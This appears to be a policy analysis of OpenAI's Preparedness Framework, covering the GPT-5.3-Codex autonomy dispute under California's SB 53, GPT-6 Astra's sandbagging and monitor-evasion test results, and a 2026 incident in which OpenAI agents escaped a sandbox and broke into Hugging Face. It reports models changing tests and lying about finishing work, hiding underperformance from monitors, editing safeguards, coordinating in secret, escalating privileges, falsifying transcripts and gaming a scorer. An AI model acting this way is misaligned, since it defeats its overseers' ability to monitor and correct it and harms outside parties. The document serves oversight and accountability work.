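METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model from November 2025, and found an improvement over GPT-5 that was in line with the existing trend. It then extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the next six months, a period that included the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and concluded that further development would pose low risk for the threats it was considering. This gives some support to OpenAI's judgement, but METR based its conclusion partly on what OpenAI had told it and said it could not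 rule out a sudden break from the trend.

The Midas Project put more weight on the trend, pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Early users of GPT-5.3-Codex also reported long projects with little supervision. One user quoted by Mowshowitz had the model convert the 1989 game SimCity to a different programming language over about four days, while giving it very little steering and reading none of the code. He warned that the model would lie about finishing its work and change tests to make them pass, so he built a system that kept checking its output against the original game.

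The evidence leaves real doubt about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Searching for bugs and converting code are long tasks, but they lack much of what makes an attack difficult, such as defenders who respond. The framework doesn't specify what OpenAI should do when it is unsure about a research category.

By contrast, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, even though it had no definitive proof that the model had reached it. Mowshowitz praised that decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy. He slightly overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI admitted it couldn't rule out "High" autonomy, since the category has no High level and OpenAI admitted only that its tests were weak. But his main point is right, because OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure about cybersecurity, while its decision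 on autonomy let it avoid a safeguard that it didn't yet have.

A company has a strong incentive to do this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said its binding commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, quotes this remark. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, and nothing public proves that OpenAI made any. But the pressure is especially hard to resist when a capability has no agreed test, because no result can contradict the company's judgement.

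OpenAI could have reduced the problem with a crude rule, such as treating a model as autonomous once it solved any CyScenarioBench challenge without a restart. GPT-5.3-Codex would have counted as non-autonomous under that rule, and outsiders would have known what result would lead OpenAI to classify the next model as autonomous.

### The promised research

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how much progress OpenAI had made on the three steps for long-range autonomy that it had promised almost ten months earlier.

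The card adds a threat scenario in which a model steals its own weights or sabotages research from inside the company. This is more specific than the framework's example of a cyberattack, but OpenAI devoted only a few sentences to it and didn't describe the steps involved. OpenAI also said it was working to strengthen its tests, and admitted that it had neither robust tests nor a threshold. It hadn't broken its promise, which had no deadline, but it now needed tests that it didn't yet have.

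OpenAI did publish some information, and the dispute was possible because it admitted that its evidence was weak. But the card has no separate update on long-range autonomy like the one on sandbagging, and it doesn't name all the proxies or explain what the internal experts considered. SAG did more than the framework requires, since for research categories it only has to assess the results of periodic reviews, not individual models. Without SAG's reasoning, however, readers can't tell whether it weighed the Cyber Range results against those from CyScenarioBench or simply accepted that the model hadn't shown the capability.

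### SB 53 and its penalties

Since 2026, SB 53 has required major AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, so a dispute like this can now be about a violation of law and not only a broken promise. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. According to Nolan, it defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

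SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said it requires them at minimum to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it when necessary. He called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. His accusation assumes that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, but the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework makes that less certain.

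If that assumption holds, the case about missing safeguards is fairly strong. The outcome would depend on whether a court accepted OpenAI's reading of an ambiguous rule and, if it did, on whether the company had enough evidence that the model wasn't autonomous. A charge of misleading the public would be weaker. Gallagher points out that OpenAI announces "the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity capability in the system card's introduction, but reveals on a later page that its internal monitoring fell short. Someone who read only the introduction could be misled, but OpenAI disclosed the problem in the same document.

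Gallagher put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and contrasted it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Nolan reported that total penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation was and how long it lasted. Mowshowitz doubted that such fines would make a company delay a release by even a day. He thought the law was valuable mainly because people easily understand the charge that a company has broken the law.

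He also noted that SB 53 perversely exposed OpenAI to penalties because the company had made a relatively good commitment and had been honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer framework or a less frank system card would have been less exposed. This matters for the research categories in particular, since OpenAI could most easily avoid another such dispute by removing the categories' remaining links to binding safeguards.

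SB 53 also does not make it easy for the state to discover a missing safeguard. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A company that skips a precaution without causing such an incident does not have to report it under that rule. Gallagher also objects that no independent body can settle a disagreement about a framework before a model is released.

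### What regulators have done since

In February 2026, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI. It would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's public actions against OpenAI since then have concerned a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

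In August, the attorney general announced a formal investigation of that break-in. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

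The suit resembles the Midas Project's complaint but doesn't repeat it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its precautions. The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, and a breach of another law can support a claim under it. But the state could win on the Hugging Face attack without a court deciding what "in conjunction with" meant.

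OpenAI's defence from February also became harder to reuse, because the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reported that Johnston said the model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. In February, OpenAI had called the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous and promised to clarify it, but the framework still did not include the clarification in September.

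## Sandbagging and undermining safeguards in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had no good test for long-range autonomy in February 2026, but it was much better prepared to test for sandbagging and undermining safeguards by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Some results were worrying. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, the company's monitors rarely noticed. There is much less evidence that Astra does this without being told to.

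### What the two categories cover

In 2023 OpenAI placed its tests for deception in the persuasion category, alongside tests of social engineering. The levels in that category measured how well a model could change people's minds, from having the effect of a low-quality article to convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that deliberately failed a biology test would not have scored higher. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, for reasons that Mowshowitz found unconvincing, but the new research tier still covered models that deceive their overseers.

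In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI described sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming", but the framework's definition is wider. It doesn't mention intent, and it would include a model that behaves carefully only when it suspects it is being tested.

OpenAI's examples of undermining safeguards include collusion between a model and the AI models that oversee it, and gradual sabotage, such as planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code.

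Sandbagging makes low scores in the Tracked Categories less trustworthy than high ones, because a model can hide a skill much more easily than it can fake one. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, and sandbagging could be a reason to doubt those two ratings, though not its Critical rating in cybersecurity.

### The two responses

The framework's response to sandbagging is better testing or "a conservative upper bound" on the model's score. If a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, as Astra is, the response to undermining safeguards is a safeguards case that holds up despite "the discovered capability and/or propensity".

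OpenAI defines the category as an ability and a propensity together, but the words "and/or" in the second response mean that it applies when testers find either one. An experiment in which testers instruct a model to sabotage something is therefore enough to trigger the response, because it shows an ability. The sandbagging row has no such wording, so OpenAI could argue that a model that sandbags only when instructed doesn't meet the definition.

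OpenAI already uses an upper bound for refusals. In Astra's biology tests, it counted each refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The method works because testers can recognise a refusal, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. To be completely safe, testers would have to count every wrong answer as correct, which would put every model over every threshold.

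A more practical bound would assume a shortfall of plausible size. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a relative loss of about 19%. In one test for Critical biological capability, Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, and it scored 0.528. If it had held back by the same proportion there, its true score would have been about 0.65, above the warning mark of 0.60. Its scores on two other tests for Critical would have stayed below their warning marks after the same adjustment, and the fourth test uses a scale on which the calculation makes no sense.

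This example shows that OpenAI could have applied the response and that most of the biology results would have held up. It doesn't suggest that Astra sandbagged, and one score above a warning mark would not by itself make the model Critical.

### What Astra did when instructed

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and 50 software tasks. It told both models to underperform and checked how often its monitors, which are other AI models, noticed. One kind of monitor looked specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The other was the first layer of the system OpenAI uses in practice, which also sees what the model does. The table shows the share of sandbagging they caught when OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection.

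| Test | Monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous knowledge | Specialised, reads reasoning only | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Questions about dangerous knowledge | Production, first layer | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Software tasks | Specialised, reads reasoning only | Did not sandbag | 0% |
| Software tasks | Production, first layer | Did not sandbag | 2.1% |

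The specialised monitor had worked almost perfectly on Sol, but the production monitor had already failed on the multiple-choice questions with that model. The production monitor also caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagged software tasks when OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

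Astra could also distort tests of the monitors. When OpenAI told it to be harder to monitor, a monitor caught less of its cheating on impossible coding tasks, while Sol's results barely changed. A misaligned model with this ability could make OpenAI's monitoring look better or worse than it is.

OpenAI did better at catching sabotage. In an isolated reconstruction of its own systems, it told Astra to complete an ordinary coding task while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected weights. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed considerably more sabotage by Astra than by Sol. A specialised monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly everything. The production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest level of alert, which pages the security team. Sabotage is easier to catch than sandbagging because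 it involves suspicious-looking actions, whereas a wrong answer could be an honest mistake.

Part of the problem is that Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. In passages of similar length, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in its own tests, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

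OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems that the model could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and a monitor that could see all its work always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. It finds this somewhat reassuring, because the risk may then be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need little written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside critique, calls OpenAI's confidence on this point unjustified.

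Even if OpenAI is right, the limit is rising. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training, but the increase is eightfold, so Astra's figure could be much too high and still exceed Sol's.

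### What Astra did without instructions

In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system but did not ask it to hide anything. In some runs, OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning. The monitor caught every attack when Astra had not been told about the monitoring, but substantially fewer when it had. OpenAI called this a propensity for evasive behaviour.

A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. A similar notice in the multiple-choice sandbagging test did not make Astra harder to catch. So Astra sometimes hides its reasoning without being asked, but in this experiment OpenAI had told it to misbehave.

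Without any such instruction, Astra mostly behaved better than Sol.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 tasks | 34 tasks |
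| Falsified data in a research task set by Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

These results are weaker evidence of a low propensity because Astra often suspected that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed this suspicion 9.6% of the time in the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests. Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for its work and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

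OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain the improvement in the coding simulation. It removed every task in which either model wrote down a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it misses any suspicions the models didn't write down, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol does. The outside critique argues that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign.

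Astra still broke rules. In one simulated task, it edited a safeguard that allowed staff to deploy only from the main version of the code, and then tried to deploy an unreviewed version. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls without the user's approval. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task. The definition of undermining safeguards doesn't depend on motive, but both cases involved ordinary engineering controls rather than protections designed to contain Astra.

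AISI found more serious behaviour in simulated hacking challenges, where Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules explicitly put the internet off limits, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research of its own accord.

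AISI's December 2025 report contained no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Two months later, Apollo saw some in GPT-5.3-Codex. The sandbagging results for Astra all come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to sandbag. The absence of spontaneous cases is weak reassurance, because the production monitor would probably have missed them.

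### Whether OpenAI applied the responses

OpenAI doesn't mention the research categories or invoke either response in the system card. It reports the sandbagging results in a chapter on monitorability and the capability ratings in a chapter on preparedness. In the preparedness chapter, OpenAI cautions that its scores are a lower bound, because better prompting or more training might bring out further ability. It does not adjust any score for possible sandbagging or explain why the sandbagging results don't change the ratings.

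OpenAI could defend this by saying that nobody told Astra to underperform on the real tests, and that an ability the model doesn't use can't distort a score. This is reasonable, but it depends on knowing that Astra doesn't use the ability, and OpenAI had just shown that it couldn't reliably tell. Even a paragraph on how much hidden underperformance it would take to change each rating would have made the ratings more convincing.

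OpenAI came closer to the response for undermining safeguards. Its threat model for Astra includes the model evading safety controls without a malicious user being involved. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection against this, with monitoring as an extra layer. It said it was confident enough to release Astra because the model behaved better in alignment tests. On this view, Astra's ability to evade some monitors matters less because the model rarely tries to do anything they would need to stop.

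The evidence that Astra is aligned depends partly on how well its reasoning can be monitored. In the coding simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning has become less informative, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The improvement over Sol is probably real, because it is large and appears in several kinds of test, but its size is less certain than the figures suggest.

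The framework's appendix describes a tougher check, in which red-teamers train or imitate an adversarial agent and monitors have to catch its harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate". The specialised sabotage monitor would pass this check, but the production monitor would fail badly on sandbagging. The appendix only gives examples of checks, so failing this one wouldn't breach the framework.

### Monitoring all work with tools

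OpenAI's main practical step was to expand its monitoring. In August, it had extended internal monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. This monitoring also covers training and tests, and staff can stop the work if the system raises an alarm. New Astra models must also pass alignment tests before employees can use them as coding agents. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

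The customer system can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. But it runs while the model is working, so harm can occur before it acts. For some requests, it can't connect the separate steps of a task or stop the model automatically. OpenAI also doesn't apply it to one interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

This monitoring is much more useful against undermining safeguards than against sandbagging, because it looks for actions that go beyond the user's instructions, such as unauthorised data transfers and destructive changes. A model can sandbag without doing either, for example by deliberately getting a biology question wrong.

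OpenAI also made a new promise that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. This is closer to a threshold than anything the framework contains for a research category. But OpenAI did not state the limit, so outsiders can't yet check future models against it.

### Progress on the promised research

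OpenAI has done more of the promised work on these two categories than on nuclear risk or replication. Its clearest progress is in measurement. For Astra, it built new tests of sabotage and covert sandbagging, and used two sets of tests from research published by its staff and collaborators. *Monitoring monitorability* (2025) covers how well a monitor can work out what a model did. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026) introduced more than 13,000 tasks that test a model's control over its reasoning. GPT-5.5 struggled to control its reasoning, but Astra struggles much less.

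Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, has shown that further training can weaken a fix. After training against scheming, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini sandbagged in none of 600 samples on one test. After further training to improve its capabilities, the number rose to 14. In many of those 14, the model reasoned about how the test would grade it instead of simply trying to answer. Outside researchers are also working on detecting sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods.

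The threat models are less detailed. OpenAI says sandbagging could create false confidence by hiding a dangerous skill or by making monitoring look more effective than it is, but it doesn't explain how either could lead to a particular wrong decision about a release. The sabotage tests are more concrete, since each one specifies a system that the model might attack.

OpenAI has been most open about the third step, publishing its findings. It listed Astra's reduced monitorability among the seven most important facts about the launch, and it published detection rates that reflect badly on its systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the concern that OpenAI might not notice undermined safeguards, and these rates raise the same concern about sandbagging. The system card does not report the outcome of any SAG review of these findings.

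## The Hugging Face break-in and the planned rewrite

OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade controls mostly by telling the model to try. In July 2026, less than two months before Astra's release, other OpenAI models got past the company's controls without being told to. They left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept long-range autonomy in the research tier because it considered the threat model immature, but these models carried out a long attack without human direction.

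### How the attack happened

An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

OpenAI was running both models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full hacking ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the sandboxes were connected to a package server, an internal service from which agents downloaded software. The agents escaped through this server.

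The trouble began two months earlier in training, when some agents received tasks that depended on files they could not reach and started leaving notes on the package server to ask other agents for help. OpenAI reconstructed what followed in an incident report published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another, then used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet | A team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
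| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | Did not notice |
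| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests, traced the Hugging Face attack to its models and announced it |

The agents operated without human direction for about five days, and the break-in took up the last three. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours.

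The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

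OpenAI at first believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

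The three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, so the only detailed account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's.

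### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it mainly used them on work it considered riskier, especially employees' use of coding agents. The monitors did not cover the research model during these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

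That estimate is plausible, but a lack of alerts wasn't the only problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant it was. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

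Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI's files therefore contained evidence about two research categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, before the attack, but the framework did not require anyone to look for it.

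Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI announced the break-in, the company described another escape from that month, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Whether this was long-range autonomy

The attack fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. The agents acted for days without human direction, and OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could attack "hardened production environments", which meets the definition's standard for a High-level threat. Exposed credentials and software flaws were enough for the agents to succeed without tricking anyone.

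The definition refers to "a model", but hundreds of agents shared the work. Many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, so perhaps no single agent carried out the whole sequence. It would be odd to exclude the attack for that reason, since no human directed any of the agents. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test that gives one agent one task, like the one OpenAI had cited in February, would not show what such a group can do.

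OpenAI came close to saying that its models had long-range autonomy. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited British tests showing that models could sustain complex attacks over long periods, and said the incident implied that this ability carried over to the real world. In its August report, OpenAI advised other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need "continuous human direction". But the report doesn't use the term "long-range autonomy" or assess the models against its definition.

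The agents' behaviour also fits the category of undermining safeguards. They got around OpenAI's network controls and worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the transcripts differed from those logs. On 19 July, agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that an autonomous model with strong hacking skills might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and the incident came close to that.

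### What the framework required

The research tier required OpenAI only to keep studying long-range autonomy and to review the findings periodically. It did not require the team that saw the message board in May to tell SAG, or require anyone to stop a test.

The rules for High cybersecurity capability might have required more. In February, OpenAI argued that these rules require misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol had High capability, and the July attack is strong evidence of autonomy, so even under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would be required before "large-scale internal deployment".

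OpenAI could reply that testing a model isn't deploying it, and that few employees used the research model. But its ExploitGym experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents. The framework defines neither "large-scale" nor "deployment", so it is unclear whether this was a large-scale deployment.

The security rules, which apply to High models even during development, imposed a firmer obligation. They include isolating workloads and giving each system only the access it needs. Before the attack, many research workloads shared the same credential for the package server, and agents used it first to build the message board and later to obtain administrator rights. Sharing the credential so widely seems inconsistent with the rule on access. That rule already applied to the Tracked Categories, which suggests that moving long-range autonomy into that tier would not have been enough to prevent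 the attack.

It is not publicly known whether SAG recommended any change. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take its completed review to SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The August report says the investigation and remedies were subject to the company's established governance processes, and it describes SAG's general role. It doesn't give SAG's conclusions or mention a recommendation about any research category.

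### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project saw the attack as proof that OpenAI's excuse from February no longer held. He was right about the models involved in the attack, but the incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with weaker hacking skills. The incident also shows that OpenAI's method offered little protection. In February the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and five months later it learned from investigating an attack that its models had the capability.

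Other critics thought the models had reached Critical in cybersecurity, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the research model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this didn't meet it. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the threshold, but noted that one version of it requires a model to develop exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels". He thought this might require an attack on the core of an operating system.

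The agents did carry out such an attack inside OpenAI on 19 July, but they adapted an exploit for a flaw that was already public, so it wouldn't meet this version of the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face fits the other version better, which is a new kind of attack devised from a general goal. OpenAI had given the agents a narrower goal, to solve a set of test problems, and they devised the attack themselves. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The critics had a good argument if that description is right.

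OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, which did not rate the research model either. By then the question mattered less in practice, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, on 19 July a different internal model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server by using material the attackers had left behind.

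On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that, besides restricting and monitoring work on Astra, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they should pause the activity.

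On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. In work led by experts, Astra also built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

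Some of these measures followed from the framework, and others were OpenAI's own idea.

| Measure | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model | No, unless the model was Critical, and OpenAI never rated it |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No; OpenAI imposed it after the Hugging Face attack. The framework requires a rapid response to security incidents, but not a pause in training |
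| Pausing Astra work that lacked stricter security | Yes; a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
| Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools | In part; the framework requires safeguards but doesn't specify this one |
| Monitoring reinforcement learning and tests with tools for all models as capable as Sol | No; Sol was only High |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | In part; OpenAI linked the delay to future versions of Astra |
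| Judging the safeguards sufficient before release | Yes |

OpenAI continued some work on Astra, namely the training and tests that already met the stricter security requirements. This complied with the framework's rule on halting development only if the requirements of 7 August amounted to "a Critical standard". The framework lists example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, so outsiders have nothing to compare the August requirements with. OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided that Astra had met them within four weeks.

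OpenAI still deserves credit for acting on a suspicion and accepting a costly delay. It improvised the measures most relevant to the research tier, the pause and the wider monitoring, in response to models that acted alone and evaded controls. No rule required OpenAI to adopt these measures, so it could also withdraw them.

### The planned rewrite

In the August announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI gave no date. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

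OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, but it has issued two related statements. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices but did not specify whether it meant a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's protections at each stage from research to public release.

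In its announcements about the revision, OpenAI has not explained what will happen to the five research categories. The September proposal, if adopted, would make them less important. It would require a safety argument for every large training run, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold, and it would be difficult to write one without considering whether the model could act alone or evade its monitors.

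OpenAI is also developing thresholds for some of this behaviour outside the framework, in its training practices and incident response plan. In the incident report, it promised rules for when misalignment during training should lead to immediate containment, and triggers for escalating cases in which a model tries to get past a boundary or coordinates with other agents without permission. These rules and triggers are closer to what critics wanted for the research tier than anything in the tier itself, but OpenAI has not published the levels at which they apply.

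The first yearly review of the framework was due by 15 April 2026, but there is no public sign that it took place. OpenAI doesn't have to announce a review or change the text after one. At the end of May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which is consistent with either no review or one that changed nothing. In February, OpenAI had promised to clarify the rule about long-range autonomy, and a spring review would have been the obvious time to do so. If OpenAI did hold a review, it left the rule ambiguous three months before its models attacked another company.

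### The dispute over the Preparedness team

It is also unclear who now does the research the tier promises. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its work had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

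OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects, but OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about whether those people still form a team.

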